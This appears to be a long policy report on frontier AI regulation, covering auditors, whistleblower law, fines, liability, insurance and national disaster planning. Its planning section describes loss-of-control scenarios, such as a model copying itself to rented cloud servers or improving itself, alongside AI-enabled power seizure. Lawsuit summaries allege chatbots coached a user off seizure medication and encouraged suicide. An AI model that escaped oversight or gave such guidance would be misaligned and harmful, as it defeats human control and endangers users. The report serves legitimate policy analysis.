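Of these, only the bill's version plainly requires someone to judge the plan itself. BillTrack50 summarises the verifiers' task as ensuring that frameworks "adequately mitigate catastrophic risks". Honest verifiers could disagree about what is adequate, and the under secretary would need experts to tell honest disagreement from leniency. CAISSI, the department's own testing centre, has few experts to spare.

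Outside audits have unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates favoured them, Saxena reports. The sponsors are revising the bill, so the details may change.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competition will improve the verifiers' methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". But developers may choose the most lenient verifier, and stricter ones would then lose business. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether the country has enough verifiers, according to PRIA.

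The threat of revocation works only if officials notice when verifiers do bad work. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could approve weak frameworks for years without anything going visibly wrong. Reports of near misses would expose poor verifiers much sooner, which is another reason to collect those reports.

### What happened in finance

Credit rating agencies have worked under similar incentives for decades. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The collapse in house prices explains some of these downgrades, and even an honest agency could have failed to predict it.

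Better evidence about competition comes from a 2011 study by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, which looked at corporate bonds during the years when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This is a problem for Fathom's argument, because more verifiers will not necessarily mean better verification if each one depends on the companies it judges.

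Financial auditing shows how governments can limit auditors' conflicts of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made lead audit partners rotate off a client after five years. The Illinois AI law has no equivalent of the inspections or the rotation, and it is unclear whether its ban on financial interests covers consulting.

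Auditors make many mistakes even when they are inspected. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed. That figure overstates the general rate, since inspectors seek out risky audits, and a deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. But it suggests that AI auditors, too, will need regular inspection as well as a licence.

Changing who picks and pays the auditor may help more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign some factories a random auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories assigned to them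 cut their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody knows which change mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. Still, a state could copy the payment rule fairly easily. Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could add audit fees and assign the auditor itself. The assignment could not be very random with so few developers and qualified firms, but Halden would no longer choose its own auditor.

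### Who can blow the whistle

Auditors need to know what to ask for, and an employee may know that a worrying test result was left out of the records. SB 53 protects some employees who disclose such information, depending on who they are, what they disclose and whom they tell.

The law's special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover a salesperson who saw an alarming email. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

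A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

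California's law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors receive quarterly summaries (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

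Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask the court for an order stopping it, and recover lawyers' fees if they win. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it mostly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may be legal. Many concerns about AI also fall well short of a catastrophe. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 53 would do little to protect an employee who complained about bias, even if the complaint was well founded.

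The Illinois law copies most of California's rules and adds the state emergency agency to the list of those an employee can report to. The list leaves out the auditor that the law makes the company hire, so an employee who told Halden's auditor about a hidden test result would have to look for protection in another law.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or a supervisor about lawbreaking, security lapses or serious dangers to public safety. A whistleblower who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

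The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and job applicants, and it lets people go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who thinks a lawful model is dangerous has less protection under it than under SB 53.

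### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that studied July's break-in at Hugging Face.

The researchers think the official reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.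 Wang said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that it agreed with the researchers about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

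The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in any detail, partly because, it says, it keeps employment matters private, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can punish a real breach more harshly when the employee is a critic.

If California law applied to the three, whether SB 53 would help them would depend on what happened. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, the law probably would not protect him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It would not matter that OpenAI had brought METR in and made him the contact. The researchers' public letter and posts would not help either, because they came after the dismissals.

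Korbak would have a better case if OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings. SB 53 protects warnings to managers, and someone who investigated the July incident plausibly counts as a covered employee. He would still need to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of mass harm, or a breach of SB 53. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be enough. If he showed reasonable cause and that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of the policy violations it has so far described only in general terms.

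Wang has the same protection for any qualifying warnings she gave, but SB 53 doesn't give employees a general right to read an executive's email. Her explanation would matter mainly as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

The federal bill would also leave disclosures to METR unprotected, because its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators. This is a problem for outside auditing because auditors learn much of what they know from conversations with staff, and employees will say less if they think a misjudged message could get them fired. The three researchers said in their letter that this had already begun to happen. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

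Companies have secrets worth protecting, and a law that let staff send anything to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator would invite theft. Legislators could protect only disclosures to auditors whom the company has hired or the law requires, and who work under a confidentiality agreement. Illinois has until January 2028 to add its own auditors to the list of permitted recipients.

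## Penalties, liability and insurance for AI harm

A developer that takes careless risks can pay for them in three ways. A government can fine it for breaking a rule, even if the breach hurt nobody. People it has harmed can sue for damages. Before any harm occurs, an insurer can charge it a higher premium than a careful developer would pay.

### Maximum fines

| | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
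|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, in court |
| Illinois | Same as New York, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct the developer's registration | Attorney general, in court; state emergency agency for the daily charge |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

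California's fine depends on how serious the violation is, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Illinois imposes a daily charge, according to a summary in the National Law Review. In Europe, the European Commission must find that a developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently before it can fine the developer, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

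Earlier versions of the American laws had much higher maximum penalties. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million. When Illinois's governor signed the state's law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

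A company with $500 million in annual revenue is about the smallest that the state fines cover. For that company, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while a fine of 3% would be $15 million. The gap widens as companies grow. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $900 million, while $1 million would be about 0.003% of revenue.

A company also has to consider how likely it is to get caught:

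expected fine = chance of detection × fine

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, could save $4 million by skipping tests it promised in its safety framework, and that officials have a one in five chance of finding out. The expected fine is $200,000 under the $1 million limit and $3 million if the fine is $15 million, both less than Halden would save. To remove the financial incentive to skip the tests, the fine would have to be at least $20 million ($4 million ÷ 0.2).

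Better detection could make up for a low fine, but only to a point. If the fine is $15 million, audits and whistleblowers would need to raise the chance of detection to about 27%. If it is $1 million, Halden saves money by skipping the tests even if it is certain to be caught. This calculation leaves out bad publicity and legal costs, which may matter more to a large company than the fine. A court might also count several violations where Halden would count one.

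### An attack on a hospital

Fines go to the government, and neither California's frontier AI law nor Illinois's lets an injured person sue over a violation of it (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Victims therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary liability law.

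Suppose a criminal uses Halden's model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The hospital turns ambulances away for three days, a patient dies on the longer journey, and repairs and lost income cost the hospital $30 million. The criminal lives abroad and has no money, so the hospital and the patient's family sue Halden. They could use three legal theories:

- **Negligence.** Halden failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing the model with a filter it knew to be weak.
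- **Product liability.** The model was a defective product, because its design was unsafe or it came without adequate warnings. In many US states, the victims would have to show that a safer design was practical, which makes this claim resemble negligence.
- **Strict liability for dangerous activities.** Halden pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, and do not appear to have extended it to frontier AI.

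A negligence claim requires that Halden owed the victims a duty of care. Companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, but they must avoid creating unreasonable dangers themselves. The family would argue that Halden created one by releasing a model that was good at hacking. Halden would reply that it knew nothing about this user's plans.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Psychotherapists sometimes have to report a patient's credible threats, and people suing over a mass shooting in Canada want a similar standard for OpenAI. The company has asked a federal court in California to reject that standard, Field (2026)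 reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

The hospital's own claim has an extra problem, because American courts often refuse to award compensation for financial losses in a negligence case when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. The family may therefore have the better case, although the hospital lost more money.

The victims must also prove causation by showing that the attack would probably have failed if Halden had acted properly. Halden could argue that the criminal would have used another model. Evidence like Anthropic's June tests, in which much weaker models reproduced the attack demonstration that Fable 5 had written, would support this argument. The argument is weak for a developer whose model is well ahead of the others.

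A user's deliberate crime can break the legal chain between a company's mistake and the harm, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. Halden's safety framework discusses hacking at length, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it. But foreseeability does not always make a company liable. Carmakers can foresee that bank robbers will use cars to escape, yet courts do not hold them liable for the robberies. In the Florida cases, OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A court would probably consider how specific the model's help was and whether Halden had left out an affordable safeguard.

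Proof may be the hardest part, because the victims have to find out which model the criminal used, and Halden holds the conversation logs. A judge can order a company to hand over its logs. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge made OpenAI give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If the criminal ran an open model on a private computer, there may be no logs.

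Under strict liability, the family would not have to show that Halden had been careless, but they would still have to show that its model was involved and affected the outcome.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

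Florida sued OpenAI in June. Texas brought a similar case in October (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*), and California sued in November. OpenAI says it keeps improving its safeguards and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Most of these states rely on consumer protection law, which has a practical advantage over the theories in the hospital example. A state generally has to prove only that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida also brought claims that are harder to prove. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The state also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida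 a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The October complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. What a developer discloses about an incident can become evidence against it, a problem that a safe harbour for incident reports would address.

The eight states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete children's data, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Enikos, a Greek news site that cites Reuters, reports that the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can guarantee in advance that the models share human values. Nobody can give that guarantee today, so the order would effectively ban OpenAI from developing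 such models. A judge seems unlikely to impose that ban in a consumer protection case.

The private lawsuits are closer to the hospital example. Early in 2026, California's courts brought twelve of them together in San Francisco. A motion there described eight of the cases, five of which concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four used negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as negligence. The law in those four cases makes it a crime to help or encourage someone to commit suicide.

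In a newer case, the family of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, alleges that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her seizure medication over about 25 days. She died in February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family's lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave. Under those rules, users could not override the limit on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice had less weight. The lawyers argue this shows that OpenAI knew how to build a safer product. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model.

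### What the courts have decided so far

Early rulings have mostly let cases continue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a company's chatbot had led her son to kill himself. The company argued that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* notes that the federal court rejected this argument for claims about the chatbot's features, such as its lack of age checks. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product. Both accounts can be right, because the May 2025 ruling decided only that the claims could proceed, and the case later settled.

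OpenAI still contends in the Florida shooting cases that ChatGPT is not a product. Around November 25, the company asked the court to dismiss the amended lawsuits (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In April, a federal judge in California allowed a wrongful-death suit to go ahead alongside a related state case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

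A case about social media may be a better guide. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge separated the design of the platforms from the content on them, which kept the case outside Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Meta expects to win on appeal.

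That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its harmful output is usually the answer itself. But Section 230 may protect AI companies less, because their models write the answers. No court appears to have held a frontier developer liable at trial for a user's crime.

### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Some legislators want to settle these questions by statute. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors and other professionals who use their models, if the developers publish enough about how the models work. Both bills date from 2025 and will lapse in early January.

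The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham proposed in February, would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have to publish a safety plan and a transparency report and follow the plan. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime the model commits without meaningful human involvement.

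Under the bill, a merely negligent developer could owe damages if such an incident had 99 victims but nothing if it had 100. The bill would also remove the threat of a lawsuit for ordinary carelessness in the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

By December 9, 2026, European Union members must adopt liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. Victims will have to prove a defect but not negligence, and judges can presume the defect or its causal link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so the patient's family could use these rules but the hospital could not.

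### Damage that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. If a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it could remove the risk by spending $300 million, society would gain, but its shareholders would be better off taking the chance.

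Those who cause harm can go unpunished when each victim loses only a little. If an AI-driven fraud takes $20 each from ten million people, the total is $200 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions help, but many victims may live in other countries or never learn which model was involved.

Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a near miss may produce no damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a developer had risked a catastrophe. Suppose an incident did $5 million in damage and revealed the 1 in 1,000 risk described above. The company could not pay $900 billion of the possible $1 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that unpaid harm equals an expected $900 million. Under Weil's approach, a court would add roughly that amount in punitive damages.

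The idea would be hard to apply because a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, or $45 million in this example. Legislators could authorise larger penalties, but they would also have to estimate the risk.

One proposal is to require AI developers to buy insurance, as drivers must. An insurer that expected a 0.5% chance of a $2 billion claim each year would charge at least $10 million a year. If better safeguards halved that chance, the premium could fall by $5 million, which would give the developer a reason to install them before anything went wrong.

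### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power is the usual model for a liability scheme that private insurers cannot support alone. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The law clarified who would be liable, required operators to buy insurance and provided a government backstop, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

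Each large American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. This arrangement gives operators a financial interest in one another's safety. Frontier AI developers could set up a similar pool, although far fewer companies would share the bill.

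Europe's main nuclear liability treaty, the Paris Convention, provides compensation in three layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member countries together. The total of €1.5 billion is not much more than the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage in California's AI law.

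*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison between AI and nuclear power because both industries can cause damage too large for ordinary compensation, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. I think this seriously weakens the comparison. Insurers seem able to price their share of the nuclear risk for each reactor, but a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while an AI model can have thousands of unknown users and be replaced within months. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

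The American scheme also caps what the industry pays. A cap makes investment possible, but it recreates the problem of the $100 billion company, because operators do not have to pay for damage above the limit. An AI scheme could reduce this effect by charging developers for the government's guarantee, with higher fees for riskier developers.

### How insurers treat AI now

The largest AI companies cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they want. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said cover in the billions "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

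The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. In January 2026 an organisation that writes standard policy forms published optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim connected with AI, according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. If the hospital in the example had a policy with such an exclusion, its own insurance might not pay either.

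Other companies see a market for AI coverage. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized American businesses cover for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, starting January 1, 2027. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excludes AI.

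Insurers often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate before they sell a policy, which serves as a rough audit. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has suggested that insurance could also help enforce the voluntary White House accord. If executives ignored a safety problem reported under the accord, their insurer might refuse to cover them personally. These pressures are useful, but an insurer that sells a $50 million policy has little reason to study a risk of $1 trillion in losses.

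### Objections to making developers pay

Many in the industry fear that liability would slow innovation. A developer that pays for all the harm its models do, but earns only part of the benefit they bring, may hold back useful features. The Wan case illustrates this concern. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and a company afraid of lawsuits might stop answering ordinary questions about medicines. This concern is a good reason to keep the negligence standard for everyday uses, so that a developer pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. It is a weaker objection to strict liability for mass-casualty disasters, because holding back a dangerous feature may be the right decision.

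Liability is harder to apply to open models. Their developers can't watch for misuse or recall a model, and a small research group could not survive a large claim. Europe's new liability rules exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that can't correct a mistake after release should take more care beforehand, but a court judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the country. Strict liability might push American companies out of open models and leave the market to competitors whom victims cannot effectively sue.

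Insurers may also refuse to cover the worst risks at any price. A law requiring $5 billion of cover today would amount to a ban, because no insurer sells that much. Legislators who do not want a ban could start by requiring the amount the market offers, raise the requirement each year, and have the government insure losses above that amount for a fee. The government would then carry the risk that private insurers had declined, and it would need its own experts to set the fee.

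## Deciding which AI disasters to prepare for

Governments cannot prepare for every disaster, so they usually estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then prepare most for those that score high on both. This method suits river floods, because officials have long records of past ones, but there are almost no records of AI disasters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude and that new abilities can appear abruptly. It proposes that governments instead start planning from what they need to be able to do in an emergency.

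### How a risk register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14, is the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published the same day, explains the scoring. For each of 95 risks, a government department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood score of 5 means a chance above 25%, a 3 means 1–5%, and a 1 means below 0.2%.

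Suppose an AI disaster would kill 50,000 people. One expert thinks it has a 2% chance of happening in the next five years, and another thinks the chance is 0.002%. The first estimate gives 1,000 expected deaths and a likelihood score of 3, while the second gives 1 expected death and a likelihood score of 1. Nobody has the data to settle which estimate is right.

The register also covers only the near future. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the classified assessment for leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit applied to the whole 2019 assessment, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report from the UK Parliament. It now applies only to deliberate attacks, and officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. Even five years may be too short if, as Winter and Bullock argue,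 competent institutions take a long time to build. The likelihood threshold matters less, since some forecasts put the likelihood of AI catastrophes well above it.

A bigger obstacle is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow-moving problem like climate change. It analyses such risks separately, in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* by the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science, and keeps the register for sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk.

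AI still affects the register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen the emergencies they plan for. One new entry is a cyberattack on a water company that could take several months to recover from, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A plan for that attack would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI, since engineers would have to restore the water supply either way. Officials can't adapt an existing plan for loss of control of an AI system, because it has no ordinary equivalent.

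### The influenza plan

Before COVID-19, Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024). Planners had two main scenarios for human disease. In one, influenza infected half the population and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new infectious disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain, according to a speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate.

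The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains why the second scenario was so mild. Officials based it entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although their expert committee had warned that it could not estimate how likely or how harmful a new disease would be. The inquiry concluded that officials could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, because coronaviruses had recently caused outbreaks of SARS and a related disease, MERS.

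Officials had put a pandemic at the top of the list, and the inquiry agrees that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. Their main mistake was to use one scenario to represent all pandemics. They had also planned more for coping with mass illness than for preventing it, so they gave too little thought to the equipment and skills they would need to stop a new disease from spreading.

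They also had not properly assessed the side effects of stopping it. Britain's GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. An AI plan could repeat this mistake if officials prepared to shut down data centres without finding out which hospitals and banks depend on them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says planners should give less weight to likelihood, and its *About this module* page recommends a wider range of scenarios.

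### Four classes of AI disaster

Mengesha and colleagues sort AI disasters into four classes. Within each class, they vary the scenarios by making three two-way choices.

| Class | An illustrative example | The three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI agents shut down a city's water supply | Intended or not; few or many actors have the ability; AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological attack | A model helps someone make a pathogen | Intended or not; authorised or not; few or many actors have the ability |
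| Loss of control | A model copies itself to rented cloud servers | Few or many actors have the ability; tangible or intangible harm; AI has or has not begun improving itself |
| Seizure of power | A leader uses AI to escape legal limits | Intended or not; authorised or not; AI acts alone or a person approves |

The classes are broader than they sound. The biological class, for example, could include a laboratory accident, because harm can be unintended. A seizure of power is unusual among them because the government itself may be the threat. Strong emergency powers that would help officials stop an escaped model could also help a leader silence opponents.

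Loss of control is the hardest class to define. People use the term for anything from an agent that deletes a customer's database to the extinction of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain, and the damage stays below $1.4 billion.
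- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at a high cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. Based on the losses known so far, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a deviation.

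A review of what researchers mean by loss of control covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction and were classed as "strict". The other eight were classed as "bounded": two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation.

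In most of the concrete scenarios, people could still regain control, which gives governments a reason to plan a response. But the 12 scenarios are poor evidence of what is likely, because they only reflect what researchers chose to write about in detail. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may also be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

Another weakness of the graph is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). The graph therefore cannot distinguish a one-day blackout that costs $50 billion from a slow infection of computer networks that costs the same over two years, though the two would need very different responses.

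### Planning around response capabilities

A response capability is something a government can do in an emergency. Military planners and disaster agencies have long worked from lists of these capabilities. In 2026 British officials assessed 23 of them and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues argue that such assessments could cover AI if officials had a good set of AI scenarios to test capabilities against.

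Their method starts by building that set. Three two-way choices give eight combinations for each of the four classes, or 32 in all. The researchers look for a published scenario to fit each combination and take the most severe one if several fit. Their paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so they evidently did not fill every combination.

They define a response capability as an action on a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for example, means cutting off computing power. They list 65 of these pairs. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

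- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Each scenario's severity is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

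A government then picks a decision rule that reflects what it cares about. Two of the rules are:

no-regret score = number of scenarios where the capability is applicable, effectiveness ≥ 2 and side effects ≤ 2

worst-case score = number of scenarios where the capability is necessary, effectiveness ≥ 2 and severity = 3

In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. "N" means the capability is necessary, and a dash means it does not apply.

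| Response capability | Cyberattack on hospitals (severity 1) | Engineered pathogen (severity 2) | Escaped model (severity 3) | Seizure of power (severity 1) | No-regret score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
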